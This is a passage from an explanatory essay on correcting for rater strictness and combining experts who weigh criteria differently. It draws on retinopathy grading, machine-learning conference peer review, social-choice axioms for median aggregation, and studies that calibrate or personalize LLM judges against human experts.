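The exam is a fairly easy case, because few people would object to removing a strict rater's effect on a student's grade. The choice is harder when the raters are doctors and their strictness determines who gets treatment.

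Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of the blood vessels in the retinas of premature infants. Most cases resolve on their own, but some lead to blindness. Doctors decide whom to treat partly by looking for "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted. The category between this and normal is called "pre-plus".

In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues asked eight experts to classify sets of 100 and 34 images. Each had more than ten years of clinical experience with the disease and more than five publications on it. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.75 and averaged only 0.30. Ophthalmology Times' *Computer-based image analysis promising for ROP* (2017) reports that one expert found plus disease in 6 of the 100 images and another in 29.

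The researchers then ranked the images from mildest to most severe by the experts' average classification. Each expert leaned consistently toward milder or more severe classifications, as if all eight saw the same range of abnormality but set their cutoffs at different points. A statistical model that used only the image and the expert's identity explained about 82% of the variation in scores on the larger set and 66% on the smaller. Differences in strictness therefore account for much of the disagreement, but about a third of the variation in the smaller set is unexplained and could reflect personal reactions and slips.

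A more direct test avoids cut-points altogether. In a companion paper also titled *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had six experts compare the 34 images in pairs, then ranked the images from each expert's answers using the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players. The experts' rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, although their diagnoses of the same images had an average kappa of 0.27.

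Comparing these two numbers is a little unfair, because kappa and correlation measure different things, and a ranking built from many comparisons averages out some mistakes. But every pair of experts' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.74. The experts clearly shared a sense of which eyes were worse, and this is some of the strongest evidence for a common scale.

### Whether severity is only a nuisance

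A common scale shows which eye is worse but not how bad an eye must be before a doctor should treat it. Two doctors can agree on how bad each eye is and still have good reasons to start treatment at different points on the scale.

Suppose treatment always works, and p is the chance of serious damage without it. A doctor who considers a missed case ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment compares an expected harm of 10p from waiting with 1 − p from treating, and should treat once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A colleague who considers a missed case only four times as bad should wait until p exceeds 20%. The second doctor will look more lenient about the disease in a Rasch analysis, but the two doctors actually disagree about the harm of treating a child who doesn't need it.

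Doctors may also have different cut-points because they disagree about what happens to untreated infants, in which case follow-up data could show who is wrong. Or they may have learned different habits in training. The official definition has used a published photograph since the 1980s to show how wide the veins must be, but experts still apply it differently.

Retina Today reports that differences in diagnosis lead to differences in treatment, so if each doctor keeps their own cut-point, an infant's care depends partly on who is on duty. That is a good reason to want one cut-point, but it doesn't justify using the panel's average, which reflects who joined the study rather than which infants went blind. A judge can reasonably predict where each infant falls on the shared scale, provided that doctors set the treatment threshold separately and can defend it.

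Newer systems often mix the two. In *SmartPlus*, Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib and colleagues (2025) used 76 images that four experts had graded from 1 to 5, and trained a model to predict the average grade as a continuous severity score. Measured against that average, the model had a squared error of 0.23, better than two of the four experts, whose errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. The experts had an advantage because each one's grades made up a quarter of the average.

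A continuous score that averages grades still depends on the graders' cut-points, so four stricter or more lenient graders would have given the same eyes different scores. The model also relied on vessel density, which is not an official criterion for plus disease. Sharafi and colleagues suggest that density may influence experts without their intending it. If so, the model has learned a standard that experts share but that differs slightly from the written one.

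### Treating the AI judge as another rater

Judges can also be too strict or too lenient compared with humans. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct for this with a framework called Bridge, which makes an assumption similar to the Rasch model's. Each response has a latent human preference score, Z_human, which influences both the humans' ratings and the judge's. The judge's own latent score is

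Z_judge = βZ_human + γ·X

where X lists features such as the length of the response, γ measures how far each feature pulls the judge away from humans, and β stretches or shrinks the scale. Humans and the judge each have a set of cut-offs that turn latent scores into ratings. A judge that is merely strict has higher cut-offs.

To fit the model, the researchers first work out how likely the judge is to give each possible score and convert these probabilities into Z_judge. They then use a small set of human ratings to estimate the rest. In tests with six judges, between 20 and 320 human-labeled examples were enough to bring the judges' predictions closer to human ratings on two benchmarks, even without any features in X. When they added features, they found that all six judges scored long responses lower than humans did, other things being equal. Earlier work had suggested that judges favour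 length. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that they compared individual responses rather than whole systems.

Bridge gives the judge its own cut-offs but uses a single set for all the human raters. If half the raters are strict and half are lenient, the model treats the difference between them as chance. It can therefore move a judge towards the human ratings without resolving their disagreement. According to the paper, the reference could be a consensus or individual judgments, so a developer still has to choose the target first.

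A simulation in the paper also shows that good predictions don't guarantee a correct scale. The researchers added a curve to the judge's latent score that the fitted model didn't allow for. With a moderate curve, the model's estimated probabilities for each human rating were off by only 0.045 on average, but its estimates of Z_human were off by 0.34, about a third of the standard deviation of the true values. Maia Polo and colleagues consider the error in Z_human less interesting, which is fair if the aim is to predict ratings, but not if it is to recover the shared scale.

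### When raters put the work in a different order

Severity correction can't help when raters disagree about which work is better. For any two items on the same task, the model's difference in log-odds for rater j is

(θ_X − c_j) − (θ_Y − c_j) = θ_X − θ_Y

The rater's severity cancels out. If X is better than Y for one rater, it has to be better for all of them.

The raters in the earlier example, who weighted novelty and feasibility differently, break this rule because they ranked ideas X and Y in opposite orders. Their average scores were the same, so the model would estimate that they were equally strict, leave their scores unadjusted, and rate X and Y as equally good. It would have to treat each rater's preference as random, however often the rater repeated it.

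Misfit statistics are supposed to catch this. For each score, the analyst subtracts the model's predicted score from the actual one, squares the difference, and divides it by the predicted variance. The average of these values for one rater is called outfit. A related statistic, infit, is less sensitive to isolated unexpected scores. Both should be about 1.

Suppose that, after allowing for severity, the model gives a rater a 90% chance of passing each of ten essays. The squared difference between the verdict and the prediction, divided by the variance, is 0.1²/0.09, or 0.11, for a pass and 0.9²/0.09, or 9, for a fail. If the rater fails one essay, as expected, the average over the ten essays is exactly 1. If the rater fails three, it is 2.8, and the analyst should find out what was wrong with those three essays. If the rater passes all ten, it is 0.11. Values well below 1 mean that the scores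 are suspiciously predictable, which can happen when raters consult each other or stick to the middle of the scale.

As a rule of thumb, Linacre accepts infit values between 0.5 and 1.5, while other researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3. In the German exam, infit ranged from 0.75 to 1.39, so the model fitted most raters reasonably well.

A high value can mean either that the rater is careless or that they have a different standard. Repeated scoring can help separate the two, as can an extra model term for how a rater treats a particular criterion or group of people. Eckes added such a term for the writers' gender and found no sign that any rater favoured men or women.

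Misfit statistics are also better at finding one unusual rater than a divided panel. A Rasch analysis uses the scores themselves to estimate how much randomness to expect. If half of the panel cares mostly about novelty and the other half about feasibility, the analysis may treat their disagreement as randomness in everyone's scores, and all the misfit values can end up near 1. A developer should therefore check whether some raters consistently rank the work differently from others before correcting for severity. Eckes reports that even trained, experienced language raters fall into types, with some putting more weight on vocabulary and syntax and others on correctness or fluency.

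In Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, Linacre writes that the latent variable is the truth and that scores which don't fit the model give a distorted picture of it. This makes sense if the scoring key was wrong or the students weren't trying. But if an expert has thought carefully about ideas X and Y and prefers Y, calling that score a distortion assumes there is one correct order, and the developer still needs to find out whether there is.

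## Building one standard from raters who weigh criteria differently

Correcting for strictness doesn't help when raters rank the work in different orders. If the orders differ because raters weight the criteria differently, a developer who wants one standard has to build it from conflicting weightings. The main argument for doing this is fairness, since whether a conference accepts a paper or a university admits an applicant should depend on the paper or applicant, not on which rater was assigned.

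Researchers have studied the problem most closely in peer review, where a few experts score a paper on criteria such as novelty and soundness and then give an overall recommendation. In 2015 the philosopher Carole Lee used the term "commensuration bias" for differences in how reviewers turn the criteria into that recommendation. A reviewer who gives novelty 80% of the weight is biased in this sense only because other reviewers give it less, which doesn't imply prejudice. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) adds that the chairs who turn recommendations into decisions have no fixed rule either, so two papers with the same criteria scores can receive different recommendations or different decisions.

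### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on which reviewers it gets. Each time, they sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the first experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second.

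| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 23.0% figure slightly understates the disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the figure is 26.6%. The committees agreed much less about the top papers. In 2021 one picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

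Differences in how raters weigh criteria explain only some of their disagreement. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews of papers that the two committees had decided differently, the leaders said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious flaw that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, or the experts disagreed about the value of the work.

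Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 scores into parts similar to those in the earlier formula: 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for severity, and 1.27 for whatever was particular to one reviewer's view of one paper. With severity removed, about half of the variance is what they call subjective opinion, and they suggest that different weightings may cause some of it. Their model has no separate term for occasion noise, so the 1.27 includes that too.

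Averaging three reviewers' scores should have reduced the effect. With these variances, two committees' average scores would correlate at 0.75 if reviewers' opinions were independent, but they correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 with 0.50, the model's value for two single reviewers. One possible reason for the low correlation is that reviewers who discuss a paper influence each other, so its score depends on their discussion as well as on who the reviewers are.

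Removing familiar prejudices would probably not stop a paper's score from depending on which experts happen to rate it. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), a study of human experts' ratings of published papers, found that gender bias made no substantive contribution to the differences in scores.

### Learning one rule from everyone's reviews

One remedy is to tell reviewers how to weigh the criteria. AAAI, another AI conference, tried this in 2013. Its chairs wanted exciting but imperfect papers, so they told reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and no 1 on any. Taken literally, this meant a very clear paper could get a strong accept even if it was below average on every other criterion. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

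Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, tell this story and propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. They assume that each reviewer uses some monotonic rule to turn criteria scores into a recommendation, meaning that if one paper scores at least as high as another on every criterion, its recommendation is at least as high too. The rule could be more complex than a weighted sum, for instance by counting novelty only once soundness passes some threshold.

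The method uses all the reviews to fit a single monotonic mapping f from criteria scores to recommendations, matching everyone's recommendations as closely as possible. Each reviewer's own recommendation is then replaced by the result of applying f to their criteria scores. Reviewers still judge how novel a paper is, for example, but f determines how much novelty counts.

"As close as possible" needs a definition. Let x_ij be the criteria scores that reviewer j gives paper i, and Y_ij the reviewer's recommendation. Noothigattu and colleagues consider a family of formulas for the total error, which they call L(p,q):

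L(p,q) = { Σ_j [ Σ_i |Y_ij − f(x_ij)|^p ]^(q/p) }^(1/q)

The inner sum adds up the errors for one reviewer's papers, and a larger p makes big errors count for more. The outer sum combines the reviewers' errors, and a larger q gives more weight to reviewers whose recommendations are furthest from the mapping. If q is infinite, only the reviewer furthest from the mapping counts.

Peer review has no correct answers to use in choosing p and q, so Noothigattu and colleagues used an approach from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. They asked which values of p and q give the method three desirable properties, or axioms.

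Consensus means that if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the mapping gives it that recommendation too. Efficiency means that if two papers' recommendations are each sorted from highest to lowest, and the first paper's are at least as high at every position, its combined score must not be lower. Strategyproofness means that no reviewer can pull the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

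They prove that only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. The proof covers the case where every reviewer rates every paper and all reviewers agree on the criteria scores, differing only in how they combine those scores.

Other values of p and q fail even in simple cases. Suppose p = 2 and q = 1, and three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0 and another 0, 1 and 0. The first paper should score at least as high as the second, but the formula gives them about 0.25 and 0.30. If q is above 1, reviewers can gain by exaggerating. For example, if two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the combined score is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1, the score they wanted, by reporting a 2.

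With p = q = 1, the formula is the sum of all the absolute errors. When every reviewer rates every paper, this sum can be minimized one paper at a time, so each paper gets the median of its recommendations, because the median minimizes absolute error. (With an even number of reviewers, the method takes the lower of the two middle scores.) The medians are automatically monotonic, because if every reviewer scores paper A at least as high as paper B, A's median can't be lower than B's.

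Because the result is the median, reviewers also can't gain by misreporting their scores. If a reviewer's score is below the median, reporting an even lower one changes nothing, and reporting one above the median can only move the result further from the reviewer's own score.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers at IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, where reviewers rated papers on five criteria. They took the median of each paper's recalculated recommendations and accepted the same share of papers as the conference had. Their list overlapped with the conference's by 79.2%, so rejected papers would have replaced about 135 of the 649 accepted ones.

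They believe the new list is better because it represents the community's opinion. The overlap shows only that the lists differ, not that the new one is better. Some of the difference may come from the conference's discussions, which no formula reproduces.

### The cost of using the median

In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) object that the median is too crude. Suppose four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8. The second paper is clearly ahead, but both have a median of 8.

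They propose a stronger axiom, consistency. Suppose two papers' recommendations are each sorted from lowest to highest. If one paper's are at least as high as the other's at every position, and higher at one or more, its combined score must be higher. The mean satisfies this axiom, but the median doesn't. However, Barceló and colleagues prove that if small changes in the scores never make a method's result jump, the method can't satisfy consensus and consistency and also be strategyproof.

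If a method scores each paper separately, a reviewer can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 4 and 6, and the method combines these into a score c, which would be 5 if it used the mean. This c must lie strictly between 4 and 6, because the pair (4, 6) must score higher than (4, 4) and lower than (6, 6). Now suppose the first reviewer thinks the paper deserves c. The honest scores, c and 6, would produce a result above c. If the reviewer reports 4 instead, the result is c, the score they wanted.

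Which property to give up depends on whether the raters have a stake in the result. Conference reviewers may have friends or rivals among the authors, so protection against manipulation is useful. Experts whom a company pays to score product ideas usually don't care which idea wins, so a developer loses little by using the mean.

More seriously, the three original axioms fail as stated when reviewers disagree about the criteria scores, as they nearly always do. Barceló and colleagues show that sensible revised versions of consensus and efficiency still hold, but strategyproofness does not, and tiny changes in the data can have large effects.

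In a simplified case, one reviewer gives a paper 6.9 for novelty and 8 overall, and two others give another paper 7.0 for novelty and 5 overall. A monotonic mapping can't give 6.9 a higher verdict than 7.0, so the two reviewers outvote the first, and the mapping turns the 8 into a 5. The 8 would have stood if the first reviewer had given 7.1 for novelty, so a method meant to make decisions less arbitrary has made this one depend on a 0.2-point difference in one score.

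The organizers of AAAI 2022 used the method more cautiously, to identify reviews with a lot of commensuration bias. A chair who looks into such a review may find a mistake, an unusual weighting or a good reason for the score that the criteria don't cover.

### How many decisions depend on it

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, treat the common mapping as something to estimate accurately, not as the outcome of a vote. Their algorithm also looks for a monotonic mapping, but it adds a penalty for departing from a weighted sum and sets the penalty's size by testing on held-out reviews. It performs about as well as ordinary linear regression when reviewers use a weighted sum, and can still learn their rule from enough data when they don't. Because the algorithm uses squared error, its mapping describes the average reviewer, not the median one.

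They applied it to 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Reviewers had scored each paper from 1 to 4 for contribution, soundness and presentation, and given an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Contribution accounted for 47% of what the criteria could predict about the rating. The best penalty was zero, and the reviewers did not use a weighted sum. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the rating when the other criteria stood at 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they stood at 3 or 4. Statements such as "this expert gives novelty 70% of the weight" therefore only approximate how people score.

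Kitch and Shah define commensuration bias as the gap between a reviewer's rating and the rating that the common mapping gives for the same criteria scores. The median gap was about 0.8 points, and 1% of reviews had a gap of more than 3. They compared the papers accepted using the reviewers' ratings with those accepted using the mapping's, and nearly 16% of decisions differed. If both lists are the same length, a little over a quarter of the papers on one list are missing from the other, somewhat more than in the IJCAI data.

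The estimate is based on a simplified conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average ratings. In reality, area chairs read the reviews and decide which papers to accept. Kitch and Shah also acknowledge that a reviewer can have a valid reason to depart from the mapping, such as a consideration that none of the three criteria covers.

There are other reasons not to attribute the whole 16% to weighting. Reviewers choose from fixed levels, while the mapping can produce ratings such as 5.1, so even a reviewer who followed it perfectly would have to round. If the mapping's ratings were spread evenly, rounding alone would create an average gap of half a point, compared with the observed average of 0.9. A reviewer who was in a bad mood when choosing the overall rating also counts as biased. Many papers are also so close to the cut-off that about 30% of decisions would flip if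 one randomly chosen reviewer's rating changed by one level. The 16% therefore reflects everything in the ratings that the three criteria don't predict, and stable differences in weighting are an unknown part of that.

If one AI judge reviewed every paper, a paper's rating would no longer depend on which reviewer it was assigned, but the judge might still weigh the criteria inconsistently or differently from the community. Kitch and Shah compared human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers with reviews by two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The variance in ratings that no monotonic mapping of the criteria could explain was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for the humans, so Llama alone was almost as inconsistent as all the human reviewers together. GPT-4o's mapping was also much closer to the human one, with an average squared difference of 0.97, against 5.16 for Llama.

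Newer models may do better, and a developer can test them the same way. A developer can also ask the judge only for criteria scores and compute the verdict with the community's mapping. Cao and colleagues did something similar when they changed their judges' weights without changing the attribute comparisons.

### When majorities contradict each other

Pooling can go wrong even when all the raters accept the same rule, which removes commensuration bias. For example, three raters might agree that a fund should back an idea if and only if it is both novel and feasible.

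| | Novel? | Feasible? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each rater's are consistent. Two of the three think the idea is novel, two think it is feasible, and two think the fund should reject it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this problem, called the discursive dilemma, well known. In 2002 they proved that no method, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent group answers under some mild-looking conditions, including that all raters count equally and that the method treats every question the same way.

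A group can avoid this problem by choosing which answers to pool. It funds the idea if it pools the judgments on each criterion and then applies the rule, but not if it pools the verdicts. Noothigattu and colleagues pool the verdicts, applying the mapping to each review and then taking the median. Neither order is more accurate in general. Pooling the criteria gives reasons that support the decision, which helps if the fund has to explain its decision, but here the fund would back an idea that two of its three experts would reject.

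The order doesn't matter if the rule is a weighted sum and the group takes means, because the mean of the raters' weighted sums equals the weighted sum of their mean scores. It does matter if the group takes medians or if the criteria interact in the rule, as they did for the ICLR reviewers.

A developer can run into the dilemma without noticing by training a judge on a majority label for each criterion and another for the verdict. Some ideas can then be labeled novel, feasible and not worth funding, even though the rubric requires funding them. The judge can't match all the labels and also follow the rubric, so a low score on these items doesn't mean it misunderstood anything.

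### Modelling each rater before combining them

Another way to reach a single score is to predict each rater's verdict and then combine the predictions by an explicit rule. This keeps the raters' standards separate until the last step, where a developer can inspect and change the rule.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, did this for diabetic eye disease, the condition in Krause and colleagues' study of retinal photographs. Doctors had graded 126,522 training images on a five-point scale, each seeing only some of them. Two doctors gave an image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, while a doctor who saw the same image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. The disagreement therefore came partly from occasion noise and partly from more stable differences between doctors.

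The researchers trained a network with 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the other doctors together. For a new image, the network predicted the grade each of the 30 doctors and the combined group would give, including doctors who had never seen it. The researchers tested the network on 3,547 images with consensus grades from three retinal specialists, like those in Krause and colleagues' study.

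| What the network did | Error on the specialists' grades |
|---|---|
| Predicted the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Predicted each doctor, then averaged equally | 21.86% |
| Predicted each doctor, then used a learned weight for each | 20.58% |

So knowing who gave each grade helped, even though the researchers wanted only one answer. To learn the weights, they used the models of doctors who hadn't graded an image to predict the grades of those who had. A doctor's weight depended on how much that doctor's model helped predict colleagues' grades. This makes sense if the doctors are all trying to detect the same disease. But if raters were weighing novelty against feasibility, the method would give more weight to those who share the majority's taste.

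Later researchers used the same design for tasks with no correct answer. For tasks such as recognizing hate speech, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) gave each annotator a separate output on a shared language model and took a majority vote of the predictions when they needed one label. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), a developer moderating comments specifies the makeup of a jury, such as how many members should come from the group that a comment is about. The system then predicts how such jurors would respond and combines their answers. The best systems in the 2025 LeWiDi competition also worked this way.

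Barceló and colleagues sketch a version for criteria scores that fits a weighted sum to each reviewer and then combines the weights. Small changes in the data no longer cause jumps, and a clearly better paper gets a higher score as long as every criterion matters to at least one reviewer. But the method loses consensus, so a paper can get a score different from the one all its reviewers gave. Weighted sums may also be a poor description of how people judge. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should get a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express.

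### Too few scores from each rater

Noothigattu and colleagues decided against fitting a separate mapping for each reviewer because most reviewers supply too few examples. In the IJCAI data, 238 of the 1,725 reviewers had reviewed only one paper, the most common number of papers was seven, and only seven reviewers had reviewed nine or more. Even a weighted sum of five criteria requires estimating six numbers, including the constant. A monotonic mapping has to cover 100,000 possible combinations of criteria scores, and seven reviews provide almost no information about most of them.

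A rater's model doesn't have to be trained on that rater's labels alone. In Guan and colleagues' network, the doctors' models shared the layers that process retinal images, and only the last step was separate for each doctor. The system in *Jury Learning* also uses what annotators from the same group have in common.

Statisticians often do the same with a weighted average of a rater's own data and everyone else's:

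estimate for rater j = [n/(n + k)] × own estimate + [k/(n + k)] × group average

Here n is the number of items the rater has scored, and k is larger when individual scores are noisy or when raters differ little. Suppose the group gives novelty 50% of the weight on average, one rater's scores suggest 80%, and k is 10. The estimate of this rater's weight on novelty is 62% after seven items and 77% after 90.

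Sharing reduces the amount of data needed, but having too little data from some raters is still a problem. Guan and colleagues still merged every doctor with fewer than 1,000 images into one composite doctor, because each set of outputs had about 10,000 weights of its own. A rule with six numbers needs far less data. The formula also makes raters with few scores look more like the group than they are. If raters with unusual standards also tend to contribute few scores, their differences will be the hardest to detect.

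### Whether the median speaks for the community

Noothigattu and colleagues begin with a highly novel paper that the community as a whole would have welcomed, but that a few reviewers reject because they care more about extensive experiments. A common mapping from criteria to verdicts would accept that paper, but it would also reject work that only a minority values.

Suppose 60% of a large group of raters weight novelty at 80% and the other 40% weight feasibility at 80%. As in the earlier example of ideas X, Y and Z, the first camp gives the novel idea X a 4.2 and the feasible idea Y a 1.8, and the second camp does the reverse. The group's median is then 4.2 for X and 1.8 for Y, the same as the majority's scores. The median matches the majority's score for every other idea too, so removing the minority would not change any score, even if it made up 49% of the group.

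Under the old lottery, three random raters would score each idea, and Y would get a median of 4.2 whenever at least two of them came from the minority, which happens about 35% of the time. The common mapping applies the same rule to every author, but it cuts the chance that work like Y gets that score from 35% to zero.

Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, as they would if both accepted the papers with the most references. If a conference is going to make mistakes, varied ones may be better, because then no type of paper is rejected every time. Their data also give little reason to trust the shared ranking of the best papers. Among accepted papers, average scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). Among rejected papers the correlation was weak but real (0.22), so reviewers were better at spotting weak papers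 than at ordering good ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but a developer who wants to override a minority of raters for the sake of accuracy would need some evidence that the shared scores track a later outcome, and for accepted papers these data don't provide it.

The mean leaves the minority some influence. It gives X 3.24 and Y 2.76, so X still wins, but an idea like Y with one more point for novelty would get 3.32 and overtake X. Under the median, that idea would get 2.6 and stay far behind. A very large q would give the minority even more influence. If q is infinite and p is 1, the L(p,q) formula has to score X and Y equally, however small the minority is. But the strategyproofness axiom rules out every q above 1, so protecting against manipulation also limits the influence of raters who honestly disagree with the majority.

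It is hard to tell from the published figures how often a real panel contains such a minority. Noothigattu and colleagues' mapping missed the IJCAI reviewers' recommendations by 0.47 points on average, which could mean that everyone was slightly off or that a few people were far off. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They had authors, reviewers, meta-reviewers and outsiders rate the quality of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, then compared one L(1,1) mapping for everybody with a separate mapping for each role. On held-out data, the separate mappings did slightly worse, with an average error of 0.465 against 0.457 for the shared mapping.

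This suggests that the four roles combine the criteria similarly. It doesn't rule out two groups of raters who weigh the criteria differently but are spread evenly across the roles. To find such groups, a developer should check the sign of each rater's errors, which Kitch and Shah's measure of bias omits. If the same people repeatedly score feasible ideas above the common mapping and novel ideas below it, they are a minority with its own standard.

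Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate mappings for sub-communities such as theorists and applied researchers, though they leave open how to compute them efficiently. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) recommends explicit criteria for each area and warns that correcting for individual reviewers' strictness can't align the areas by itself. Separate rules are easy to defend when a paper's subject decides which one applies, but harder when the groups are simply people with different tastes. Someone then has to assign each paper to a group, and the verdict again depends on which group the paper happens to get.

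Another option is to use individual models, which let a developer decide openly how much the minority should count. Giving the minority seats on a simulated jury is not enough, because even five seats out of twelve would have no effect on a median or a majority vote if the other seven jurors agreed. A fund that can back ten ideas could instead take six from the top of the majority's ranking and four from the top of the minority's. Ideas X and Y might then both get money, which no single ranking guarantees. But the fund would have to justify the split between six and four on grounds other than the raters' scores.

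## The case for predicting each rater

A developer with a model of each rater can merge the models' predictions by majority vote, as one method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does, or keep them separate. Hirota and colleagues, whose two judges gave the medical-records idea a 2 and a 4, favour keeping them separate. They argue that experts who disagree with each other are still individually consistent, so pooling their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. Modelling each expert separately would represent them more faithfully.

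Experiments can test whether experts are consistent and whether pooling their verdicts misrepresents them. But even if both are true, that doesn't show that a judge should predict each expert's verdicts, because an expert can be consistently wrong.

### 3,109 scores for 307 ideas

In April 2026 Hirota and colleagues described PBIG-DATA, a set of 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas. AI systems wrote each idea from a patent in natural language processing (NLP), computer science or materials chemistry. Twelve experts scored the NLP ideas, eleven the computer-science ideas and four the chemistry ideas. All had at least five years of professional experience in the field.

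The experts used six criteria, each with its own scale. This is how far they agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Criterion | Scale | NLP | Computer science | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1–4 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | 1–4 | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 1–5 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | 1–4 | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
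| Need validity (business products) | 0–3 | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Market size (business products) | 0–3 | 0.48 | −0.31 | 0.08 |

Eight of the 18 agreement figures are negative, and only innovativeness is clearly positive in all three fields. The disagreement is between experts of the same type. According to *PBIG-DATA* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Japanese paper on the same data, technical experts scored the technical criteria and business experts scored need and market size.

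Some of the low alpha values may have causes other than a clash of standards. Experts' average scores differed widely, especially for need and market size, and differences in strictness lower alpha. Experts who found an idea too vague to picture as a product also gave it a 1 or 2 for specificity and skipped the other criteria. This removed weak ideas, so the remaining ones were probably more alike, which also lowers alpha.

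The scale for competitive advantage is itself a problem because it records the answers to two yes-or-no questions as one number. The questions are whether the patent is essential to the idea and whether the idea is hard to imitate. A 1 means "no" to both, a 2 means "yes" only to the first, and a 3 means "yes" only to the second. Experts who give a 2 and a 3 therefore disagree on both questions, although their scores are only one point apart. A 1 and a 3 are two points apart but reflect disagreement on only one question.

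### Three judges

Hirota and colleagues then used four Qwen3 models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, to predict individual experts' scores. A zero-shot judge received only the rubric. An aggregate judge also received up to nine ideas scored by other experts, and a personalized judge received the rubric and up to nine ideas scored by the expert it had to predict. They took the majority of each judge's three predictions.

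For most criteria and model sizes, the personalized judge came closest to the expert, followed by the aggregate judge. The zero-shot judge's alpha was near zero on many criteria, so the rubric alone was a poor guide to an expert's verdicts on those criteria. The personalized judge's advantage was larger with bigger models. *PBIG-DATA* reports that in models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, an expert's own examples sometimes worked worse than other people's.

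A judge can raise its alpha just by learning that an expert is strict. The ideas each judge would select help show whether the personalized judge had learned more than this. Hirota and colleagues measured selection in two ways, using judges with nine examples. The first is Jaccard similarity, the number of ideas that both expert and judge scored above their own medians, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The second is the share of the expert's top half that was also in the judge's top half. Strictness affects neither measure, because each compares a rater's scores only with that rater's other scores.

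They also repeated the main comparison with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and measured its alpha with the experts. In each pair of figures below, the aggregate judge comes first and the personalized judge second.

| Criterion | Jaccard similarity | Top-half overlap | Alpha, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.747 → 0.780 | 0.594 → 0.638 | −0.083 → 0.084 |
| Technical validity | 0.594 → 0.714 | 0.455 → 0.621 | −0.042 → −0.012 |
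| Innovativeness | 0.759 → 0.715 | 0.681 → 0.560 | 0.235 → 0.233 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.718 → 0.725 | 0.660 → 0.638 | −0.028 → −0.119 |
| Need validity | 0.483 → 0.574 | 0.611 → 0.619 | 0.189 → 0.404 |
| Market size | 0.567 → 0.648 | 0.486 → 0.667 | 0.048 → 0.257 |

The gains on technical validity and market size are large, and strictness can't explain them in the first two columns. For these criteria, an expert's past scores seem to help predict which ideas that expert will prefer. But the tables give no margins of error, so a difference as small as 0.718 against 0.725 means little.

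On innovativeness, personalization made selection worse by both measures and made no real difference for GPT-5 mini. The experts also agreed most on this criterion. If they largely share a standard for innovativeness, colleagues' scores may predict an expert's verdicts nearly as well as the expert's own scores do, and nine examples from several people may be more varied than nine from one. Hirota and colleagues did not test this explanation.

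With GPT-5 mini, personalization reduced alpha on competitive advantage from −0.028 to −0.119, perhaps partly because the scale is awkward. On technical validity, alpha was nominally higher with personalization but slightly below zero in both versions, so the model didn't learn to predict the experts' scores from either set of examples.

### What the personalized judge's win shows

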